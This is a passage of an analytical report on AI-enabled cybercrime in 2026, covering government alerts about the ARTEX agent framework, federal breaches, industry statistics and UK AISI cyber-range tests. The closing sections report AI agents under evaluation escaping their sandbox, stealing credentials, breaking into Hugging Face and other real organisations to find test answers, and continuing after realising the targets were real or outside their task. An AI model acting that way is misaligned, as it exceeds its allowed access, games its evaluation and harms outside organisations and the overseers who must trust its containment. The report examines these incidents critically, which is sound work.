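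Evidence from Canada gives this some support. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the government body that advises organisations on cyber defence, published a notice about attackers' growing use of automated and AI-enabled tools. Its officials said they had dealt with incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to cloud systems within three hours of selecting a target. Storm-0940 may also have carried out some of these attacks.

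On 30 November, CISA offered more direct evidence in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reporting that it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving ARTEX, Cairn and similar software. The incidents affected federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and organisations that run critical infrastructure. CISA helps victims respond to attacks, so it did not have to rely on what an AI developer could see of a customer's requests. Its statement is the firmest public confirmation that attackers have used these frameworks against American government bodies.

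CISA found that the frameworks let attackers work faster, go after more organisations and try a greater variety of routes into each one, but do not change their methods or the vulnerabilities they target. This matches GAO's conclusion from earlier cases that AI magnifies traditional attacks. Because the methods are the same, CISA gives the familiar advice to put fewer systems on the internet, install updates promptly and use login checks that a fake message cannot defeat.

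On 1 December, FBI director Kash Patel promoted the bureau's Countershift programme, a six-step approach meant to help organisations prepare for attacks and report them sooner, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026). Four days later, the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The FBI wrote that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other sectors since at least October, and called ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

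The December notice draws on the FBI's own investigations and victims' reports, as well as company research. It describes how investigators can recognise an AI agent at work. An agent decides quickly, changes a failed request almost at once and tries new credentials as soon as it finds them. These signs are useful but not conclusive, because a well-written script can also be fast and attackers can disguise some of the traces. Victims who keep poor records may never learn whether an agent was involved.

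The FBI advised organisations to let their systems cut off a stolen login or isolate an infected machine automatically, and to have staff review the decision afterwards. The usual practice is to wait for a person to approve such steps, so this is a real change for defenders, but the alerts place no duty on the companies that make AI models.

### The breaches of federal systems

Many federal bodies disclosed breaches in the same weeks. Greig's report on the CISA alert mentions, as background, the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the federal courts, the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It does not claim that AI played a part in each breach.

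On 4 December *The New York Times* reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to China in several of these cases. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the officials were "quite confident" that such hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. They were less sure about two other attacks, though officials and outside experts thought it likely that hackers linked to China had used ARTEX in both. One was on the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police forces across the country consult. The other was on the Agriculture Department, where it interrupted the online systems that pay farmers.

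ARTEX's role in the CIA breach is less clear. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) includes the breach among the attacks that used the tool. *US agency breaches raise alarm* (Pavithran) first lists the CIA among the suspected targets of hackers using ARTEX, but its more detailed account connects the tool only with the FBI database and the Agriculture Department. The table separates evidence of AI use from evidence about who was responsible.

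| Victim | Did the attackers use AI? | Was China responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies that CISA did not name | Yes, according to CISA | CISA blamed nobody |
| System used by the CIA and other spy agencies | Suspected, but the reports are not clear | Officials were "quite confident" that the hackers had links to China |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center | Likely, according to officials and experts | Likely, according to the same people |
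| Agriculture Department | Likely, according to officials and experts | Likely, according to the same people |
| Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and the federal courts | Greig reports breaches but no finding about AI | Greig reports no finding |

CISA confirmed that attackers had used AI frameworks against federal agencies but did not say which ones, while officials speaking to reporters named some agencies but mostly offered judgements of what was likely. The attacks CISA confirmed may well include the breaches at the FBI and the Agriculture Department, though it has not confirmed this.

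The use of ARTEX is weak evidence that China was involved, because anyone could download it for free and Microsoft has found attackers from various regions using it. Inquisitr cites a *New York Post* report that described the tool's presence in all three attacks as a major sign of Chinese involvement. The officials may have better reasons, not made public, for their confidence. The *Times* also drew on research by SpyCloud, a Texas security firm that had examined a server the hackers appeared to have rented.

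The FBI has been more cautious in public. In its November alert, it did not connect ARTEX with the federal breaches or blame China for them, as Pavithran points out. In its December notice, it did not name the targeted agencies or say who was responsible, and it announced no arrests, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, rejected the accusations as "politically motivated disinformation".

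It is also unclear how much damage the hackers did. The *Times* could not establish how serious any of the breaches was. An American official told the Associated Press that the breach of the CIA system involved no classified information and that the agencies had resolved it. Officials thought AI had probably allowed the hackers to carry out several intrusions in quick succession, which fits CISA's emphasis on speed and scale.

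An FBI official saw no apparent connection between ARTEX and November's problems on the NSA's internal network, the banking outages involving JPMorgan Chase, the failure of Microsoft Outlook or the computer upgrade that grounded flights nationwide, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). Officials attributed most of that month's disruptions to technical faults, so anyone who judged the size of the AI threat from the headlines would have overestimated it.

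### Which models the attackers used

ARTEX works with American models, but most of the attackers whose copies researchers examined had chosen Chinese ones. The FBI said DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were cheap and capable enough, and showed no visible safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing. The state hackers of 2025 had made a similar claim to Claude before Anthropic stopped them.

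Most of the protections described so far depend on the developer. But American agencies cannot count on a Chinese company to ban suspicious customers and share what it has seen, and no developer can monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately.

The choice of models also suggests that attackers did not need the most capable ones. Flash models, which are built to be fast and cheap, were good enough for attacks that alarmed several governments when a framework organised the work and victims had not fixed old weaknesses. That limits how much of this crime the US could have prevented by testing American frontier models before release.

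DeepSeek may have been popular with attackers because Claude and GPT refused their requests or because the developers of those models closed their accounts. In that case, American safeguards were working but also sent attackers elsewhere. Or attackers may simply have wanted the lowest price, in which case the safeguards had little to do with it. The FBI names both cost and weak safeguards but does not say which mattered more. Amazon's discovery complicates the price explanation, since an attacker who runs agents on stolen accounts doesn't pay for the model.

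The evidence also comes only from the copies of ARTEX that researchers examined. A careful group would hide its console and might well choose a different model. Some criminals still use American models; the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude.

### What the alerts leave out

None of the US alerts gives a total number of incidents. CISA wrote of "numerous" incidents, and a spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had breached with these frameworks. CISA also did not separate successful break-ins from failed attempts, a distinction that mattered greatly in the ConnectWise case. The agencies published no estimate of victims' financial losses or recovery costs.

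The alerts also mix crime with espionage. The FBI's November alert covers both the thefts from South Korean institutions and the ConnectWise attack, because defenders have to stop both in the same way. This seriously limits the alerts' use as evidence of whether AI-enabled cybercrime has grown. The best-documented thefts for money took place in Asia, while the attacks that caused the most concern in Washington look more like spying.

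The most important omission is a comparison with attacks that did not use AI. CISA concluded that the frameworks increase speed and scale "relative to traditional offensive cyber campaigns", but it published no figures for either kind. The FBI did not say how long skilled people take to reach the same point in a similar network, so it is unclear whether three hours is fast. A fair comparison would measure how long attacks on similar targets took, and how often they succeeded, with and without a framework. Incident-response firms have reported large increases in their own work, but those increases do not show how many breaches involved AI.

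The alerts can still be right despite these gaps. Agencies issue alerts to get organisations to act quickly, and a network manager doesn't need to know the national total to install an update. CISA may also have had reasons to withhold some details, such as ongoing investigations. It was in a good position to see that attackers were moving faster and trying more targets, but it has not published the data outsiders would need to measure the difference.

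## Counts and surveys: how much AI-enabled cybercrime there is

CISA and the FBI gave no totals in their autumn alerts, so most estimates of how much cybercrime has grown come from companies that sell security products or help victims recover. Some count attempted attacks, while others count successful break-ins, calls for help, or victims whom ransomware gangs name online, and one of these counts can rise while another falls. Most of them also cover all cybercrime, with or without AI, so they are better evidence that cybercrime has grown than of why it has grown.

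### The surge in calls for help

Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance companies about October 2026, which people in the industry were calling "Black October". Incident responders are specialists called in after a break-in to remove the intruder and repair the damage. Most of the companies reported sharp increases in breaches, and many put the increase between 30% and 100%, according to Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Some compared October with October 2025, and others with the rest of 2026.

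| Company | What it counted | Comparison | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks | October 2025 | Tripled |
| Kroll, LevelBlue, Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 72%, 60% and 27% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or similar periods | Up by about two-thirds |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 41% |
| Cisco | Incidents | Its average for 2026 | More than doubled |
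| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers | Not stated | Up fivefold |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |

Most of the companies recorded a rise at the same time, which is good evidence that break-ins increased, because they compete with one another, work in several countries and keep their own records. They do have an incentive to report a rise, since a surge in attacks brings in customers, but Sophos and Huntress had the same incentive and reported no increase.

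The size of the rise is much less certain. None of the companies gave a rate per customer, so one that gained many clients that year would see more incidents even if each client was no more likely to suffer a break-in. An insurer could correct for this because it knows how many policies it has sold, but the story gives no insurer's figures.

Calls for help are a weaker measure than incidents because several companies can count the same victim. Guy Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, said that his company turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. Those victims presumably called Sygnia's competitors, which would have added the calls to their own totals.

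Break-ins may be increasing without serious ones becoming more common. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, said that minor intrusions had risen sharply while severe incidents stayed level, and he was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. Rapid7 had seen volume rise all year, so at least part of the increase began before anyone could download ARTEX. Sophos recorded no more incidents than a year earlier but 23% more billable hours, which suggests that each incident took longer.

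*The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes defenders coping with attacks, newly found vulnerabilities and false alarms all at once, so their exhaustion is a poor measure of crime. Monthly financial losses are not a much better measure. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, and that one theft would outweigh most other losses in a monthly total.

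Kobie (2026) also overstated the survey's findings in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, writing that data breaches had doubled since last year. A 100% increase was only the top of the survey's 30% to 100% range.

### Attempted attacks and ransomware victims

Check Point publishes a monthly count of attacks per organisation. *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the average organisation faced 2,550 attacks a week in October 2026. Nearly all of these must have failed or done little harm, because no organisation could survive that many successful break-ins.

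The table shows this count beside the number of ransomware victims that became public each month. The July and August attack figures come from Gibson's *Ransomware attacks double as cyberthreats continue to rise* (2026) and *August cyberthreats surge as ransomware nearly doubles* (2026). The September figure comes from *Check Point* (2026), in the Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение.

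| Month in 2026 | Weekly attacks per organisation | Change from a year earlier | Publicly reported ransomware victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 2,336 | Up 16% | 964 |
| August | 2,422 | Up 22% | 1,042 |
| September | 2,803 | Up 48% | 824 |
| October | 2,550 | Up 32% | 1,063 |

The percentages imply that organisations faced roughly 1,900 to 2,000 attacks a week throughout the same months of 2025. The yearly increases therefore come from growth in Check Point's count during 2026, not from an unusually quiet period the year before.

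Growth in attempted attacks was fastest in September, soon after attackers began using ARTEX, which would fit the idea that AI agents caused it. October fits less well, because attempts fell by 9% from September, even though incident responders remember October as the worst month. Most of the exposed ARTEX consoles reported by The Hacker News first appeared after 8 October, so more copies of the software did not immediately bring more attempts against Check Point's customers. Attackers with agents might have been succeeding more often with fewer attempts, or they might have been attacking organisations that Check Point does not protect.

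The two counts in the table moved in opposite directions in September and October. In September, attempts rose by 16% while ransomware victims fell by about a fifth. In October, attempts fell while ransomware reached a record high. Either month's figures could therefore be used to argue that crime was rising or that it was falling. Over the whole year, though, both counts rose substantially.

Ransomware gangs supply most of the victim count themselves. They name victims on leak sites, where they threaten to publish stolen data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reported Check Point's count of 2,830 listed victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter on record. Gangs can lie or list old cases. DeadLock, for example, posted most of its victims in a single batch in July, apparently from older attacks it had never announced.

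Gangs mainly list victims who have not paid, so the lists can also grow because fewer victims pay. The *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), from the security company Semperis, found that 59% of victims had paid a ransom, down from 69% the year before. That means the share who refused rose from 31% to 41%. If gangs listed everyone who refused, their lists would grow by about a third even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The drop in payments cannot explain all of the growth, because the August total was nearly double that of a year earlier.

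The number of gangs with at least one listed victim rose from 91 to 117 in one quarter, and 42 of them had never listed a victim before. The increase is consistent with AI making it easier to start a gang, and one newcomer that used AI tools extensively was among the three most active groups in October. But some of the new names may belong to experienced criminals, because gangs also multiply when they split up. Police disrupted the large gang LockBit in 2024, and researchers think many of its former partners moved to its rivals.

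Figures from before the autumn give little sign that AI had transformed ransomware. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a polling firm's survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year. The typical ransom demand and payment had both fallen, although the average cost of recovery had risen. Software vulnerabilities were no longer the most common way in, as they had been for the previous three years. They would probably have remained so if criminals had been using AI to find and exploit flaws on a large scale. However, the survey ran from January to March 2026, before ARTEX and several of the most capable models came out.

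### What "linked to AI" meant

The best-known estimate of AI's share of ransomware, 84%, comes from the same Semperis report and reached a wide audience through CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). For the report, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries during the first half of 2026. Semperis sells products that protect and restore the systems that control logins.

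The 84% combines two different groups. THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) explains that 40% of respondents reported AI-based attacks, while 44% said that attackers had manipulated the victim's own AI agents or systems. An intruder who stole the password to a company's chatbot could put the company in the second group without using any AI. Only the 40%, less than half of the headline figure, clearly describes criminals using AI as a tool.

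Both numbers are also shares of victims, not of attacks. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 69% of organisations in the Semperis survey had suffered several successful attacks within a year. An organisation that had suffered five attacks, only one of them using AI, would still count towards the 84%. CBS's opening sentence correctly refers to surveyed victims, but its headline wrongly refers to attacks, as does Semperis's own website.

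The Semperis survey cannot show whether ransomware is becoming more common, because it included only organisations whose business an attack had already disrupted. Semperis also chose its sample differently in earlier years, so a change in the percentage could reflect a change in who was surveyed. Even so, Semperis (2026) announced "increases in AI-driven attacks" in the title of its press release.

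Proofpoint, which sells email security among other products, asked a different question and got a higher number. In its *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of ransomware victims said that AI had made the attack more effective. The company surveyed 953 security staff in 12 countries, according to *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026) on the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch.

These two surveys are hard to reconcile. AI can't make an attack more effective unless the attacker uses it, so one would expect Proofpoint's figure to be lower than the 40% in the Semperis survey. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but more likely the respondents were guessing. A victim sees a convincing email or a fast intruder, and usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI. To judge that AI made the attack more effective, the victim would also have to know how well it would have gone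 without AI.

### An example with invented figures

Even accurate labels would not show how much crime AI had caused. Suppose an incident-response firm handles 100 breaches one November and 165 the next, and its investigators find a link to AI in 84% of the second year's cases, or about 139. Those figures would not establish that AI caused most of the second year's breaches, or even all of the increase.

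The firm's caseload rose by only 65 breaches, from 100 to 165. Even if all 65 additional breaches were linked to AI, another 74 linked cases would remain, which is fewer than the 100 the firm was already handling. Many of them may be crimes that would have happened without AI, committed by people who now use it for part of the work.

The label does not show that AI caused the other 65 either. The firm may have signed up more customers, a competitor may have referred victims it was too busy to help, or a new gang may have become active in the firm's region. Any of these could have raised the total, even if most of the criminals happened to be using AI.

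AI could also have caused more than 65 breaches. If better defences would have cut the total from 100 to 80 without AI, then AI would have caused 85 breaches, although the total rose by only 65. The firm's two numbers are compatible with AI having caused almost none of its cases or more than the entire increase.

A yearly breakdown of cases with and without AI would narrow the range. If the firm had found AI in 30 of its 100 cases in the first year, AI-linked cases would have risen by 109 while the others fell from 70 to 26. That would suggest that many attackers had switched to AI and that the switch explained much of the apparent boom. If the cases without AI had stayed at 70, it would be more plausible that AI had added new crime. None of the companies in the Reuters survey published such a breakdown.

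Investigators would still have to label the cases correctly, which is difficult. CISA and THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) both reported that AI mostly speeds up familiar methods, so an attack that uses AI may leave much the same traces as one that doesn't.

### Criminal markets and forums

Some researchers avoid the problem of labelling attacks by watching what criminals say and sell. Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, studied 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five specialised criminal markets. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* that posts there about AI tools for crime rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, a 39-fold increase.

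The increase of more than 3,800% is so large partly because the starting number, 38, was small. The figure also counts posts rather than sales or attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official who leads Halcyon's ransomware research, explained that sellers use automated Telegram accounts and advertise in several places at once so they can stay in business if the police close one of them. A single product could therefore account for many posts.

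The study is more informative about prices. Most offers were for stolen accounts with ordinary AI services or for ways around their safeguards. A stolen ChatGPT account cost as little as 10 cents, and many other tools had free versions. Cost would hardly have held back someone who wanted to commit crimes with AI in early 2026, although buying an account does not give someone hacking skills.

For the same period, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), which covers January and February, described more experimentation than routine use, with only "early signs" that criminals were using AI as a working part of live attacks. Commercial models were still the most productive choice, even for openly malicious users. These findings are consistent with Halcyon's figures, since criminals can be excited about a new tool for months before they get much out of it.

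By November Check Point had much stronger evidence of use, from looking inside attackers' ARTEX consoles. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in one campaign the agents produced more than 400,000 messages while working on 292 targets, and the attacker gave no instructions after the initial set-up. That is almost 1,400 messages per target, far more than one person could have written.

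Evidence from the start of 2026 that criminals made little practical use of AI agents is therefore out of date. However, the November study does not show how common such campaigns are. A target is any organisation that the agents tried to attack, whether or not they got in. The agents still made many mistakes. Check Point selected its cases by finding ARTEX consoles, so it could not compare them with criminals who did not use AI.

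Studies of cybercrime forums can understate how much the most skilled criminals use AI, because these groups have little reason to discuss their methods where researchers and police can read them. The studies can also overstate interest in AI among ordinary criminals, because beginners and scammers post a great deal.

### Published incidents and hidden ones

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database of published cases, is the nearest thing to a running total of AI-enabled attacks. It lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers had used AI. Of these, 27 took place in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The database covers AI-assisted attacks of any kind, not only crimes committed for gain.

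The compilers grade 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, for example because the AI company had records of the attacker's requests. In another 110, a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The evidence for the remaining 33 is thin. Only 57 cases had reports from two or more independent publishers, so most depend on a single organisation's account.

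The compilers warn that their count includes only cases that people noticed and wrote up. Journalists and security companies paid far more attention to AI in 2026 than in 2024, which alone would have raised the count. The share of cases in which AI carried out attack work itself may be more informative. It rose from 16% in 2025 (13 of 80 cases) to 45% in 2026 (79 of 177). Greater attention would not necessarily change that share, although it could if publishers prefer stories about autonomous attacks.

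Better detection creates a similar problem inside companies. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts at security operations centres, the teams that monitor a company's systems for threats, rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and only 5.8% were genuine risks. Much of the increase came as employees adopted their own AI tools, so alerts would have risen sharply even if criminals had changed nothing.

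Other errors make the numbers too low. Victims often keep quiet about a break-in to protect their reputation, especially if they have paid a ransom. Investigators may also miss AI's role in making attack software, because it is often invisible in the finished product. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of VoidLink, a set of attack tools with 88,000 lines of code that one developer produced with an AI programming environment.

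These errors may not cancel out, and they can change from year to year. The recorded number of AI-linked cases would rise if investigators learned to recognise AI agents during 2026, or fall if attackers learned to hide them, even if agents were just as active as before.

Official crime figures also miss unreported crimes, and they are slow to appear. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counts only the complaints that victims file and normally publishes a year's totals the following spring, so figures covering autumn 2026 would normally appear in spring 2027. Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes a regular assessment of internet crime that mainly describes trends and methods. Neither body can tell what software an offender used unless an investigation uncovers it, and most complaints are never investigated.

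### Two scares in the autumn of 2026

In October, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, caused alarm before there was much crime to count. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to find the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes.

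Several European governments took websites offline that day. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to theirs. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

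The attacks on the decoys show that the danger was real. The quick fixes and website closures may have prevented a disaster, and five days is too short to rule out break-ins that owners had not yet noticed. Still, counting PHP2Shell as a wave of AI-enabled crime on 21 October would have meant treating a predicted wave as an actual one. The known use of AI was beneficial, because researchers used it to find the flaws, which they then reported.

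The second scare began with the mid-November outages at Microsoft, the banks and the NSA and the halt to flights. Officials mostly attributed these to technical faults. The outages began on Thursday 12 November, and the FBI issued its ARTEX alert the next day. Its Dallas office shared the alert on X, where the post got more than five million views, and many people suspected that the alert and the outages were connected.

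*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence of an attack had emerged by the evening of 17 November, but some of the failures were still unexplained, which left room for speculation. The NSA, for instance, said its trouble arose during scheduled maintenance but did not explain exactly what went wrong. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, said it was too early to know whether there had been "some malignant activity" and asked for a briefing.

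A real attack did happen on the Monday of the bank outages. Hackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely, which companies use to test and improve their websites, and inserted malicious code into the sites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN, Zoom and Equifax. Stanton reports no evidence that they used AI.

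## Tests of models' hacking ability, and the break-ins during testing

Controlled tests are a better measure of what AI adds to hacking than counts of real attacks, which cannot separate AI's contribution from what criminals would have managed without it. Testers can give several models the same network to attack and compare how far each one gets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a series of these tests, and the models' results improved quickly during 2026. That year, models being tested at AISI and at two AI companies attacked real organisations' computers.

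### How a cyber range works

The simplest tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of data, the flag. Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model attempts a whole attack. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that public capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring a defender would use.

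One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. The model works alone until it completes every step or reaches a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The testers record how many steps it completes, and they repeat the test because the same model may get much further in one attempt than in another.

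AISI found that models kept making progress as they used more tokens, and expected further gains beyond the tests' token limit. A criminal with more money to spend might therefore get more out of a model than the testers did. But AISI acknowledged that its early ranges had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### From the first success to the hardest network

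Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

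OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had done better on the same range and also completed Cooling Tower, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

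AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December, it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table shows how often each model completed a whole attack.

| Model | Range | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
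| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault prevented GPT-6 Astra from making a twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

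Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so Mythos Preview's improvement between April and May might have been partly luck. The December result is much clearer, because 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true rate of at least 73% at the same confidence level, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on the easier range a few months before, never succeeded.

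Zero Energy also differs from The Last Ones, an earlier range that AISI built with a route through it for the attacker to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists considered likely attacks on Zero Energy and reviewed the network's design for security, and that nobody deliberately left a way in. The models had to discover a route that the designers did not know about. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt was $168. Its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

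Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The effect of this error is unclear. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the test was still difficult for a strong model, but the Astra models might have succeeded less often without the extra access.

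OpenAI had rated the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol as "High", but after preliminary tests of its upcoming Astra model, it could not rule out the more serious "Critical" level. OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The Zero Energy test used one simulated network, so it is better evidence for the second ability than for the first.

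*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, is more cautious. It concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's network attack test and 100% on its test of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Evasion matters little on a range without defenders, so a model could do very well on Zero Energy and still set off alarms at a company that monitors its network.

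### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. The company gave the model to selected partners and backed an initiative worth more than $100 million to "secure the world's most critical software", according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Attackers who later obtained a similar model could not exploit flaws that the partners had already fixed.

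This approach depends on the partners working faster than rival developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. AISI found similar results for the two models on one set of expert challenges, with average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

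The sceptics' evidence may mean that Anthropic overstated the danger, or that OpenAI caught up within weeks. AISI's results favour the second explanation, since Mythos and OpenAI's model both completed The Last Ones and no earlier model had. Even so, the restriction gave defenders little time before Mythos had an equal. AISI also did not show that Mythos could defeat a well-defended company's security. In April it limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business networks that the attacker had already entered.

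Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June. Partners receive it without the usual protections against malicious hacking so that they can use it for defensive work. Ordinary customers get models with those protections, such as Claude Fable 5. Testers also need models with reduced safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Several of the summer's break-ins involved models with reduced safeguards.

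### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got onto the internet and looked for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

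OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained limited private data and acquired logins for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products. It had earlier found that the agents used publicly exposed logins to enter four accounts on four other online services.

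An unreleased research model did most of this. The test may have encouraged it, because 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was probably outside their assignment and continued anyway. The agents had no financial motive, but they collected passwords, moved between machines and copied private data, as criminal hackers do.

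Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeats a claim by Bloomberg's sources that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. But according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents obtained working Hugging Face logins on 10 July and had spread across several groups of its servers by 12 July. Before those two or three days, agents had spent weeks learning how to get around OpenAI's controls and leaving each other notes. A person might still have taken much longer, but nobody tested this.

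### Other break-ins and unplanned actions

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins at three organisations by three Claude models. All the break-ins happened during tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

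In the most serious case, the fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third case, an internal research model broke into a company's web application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

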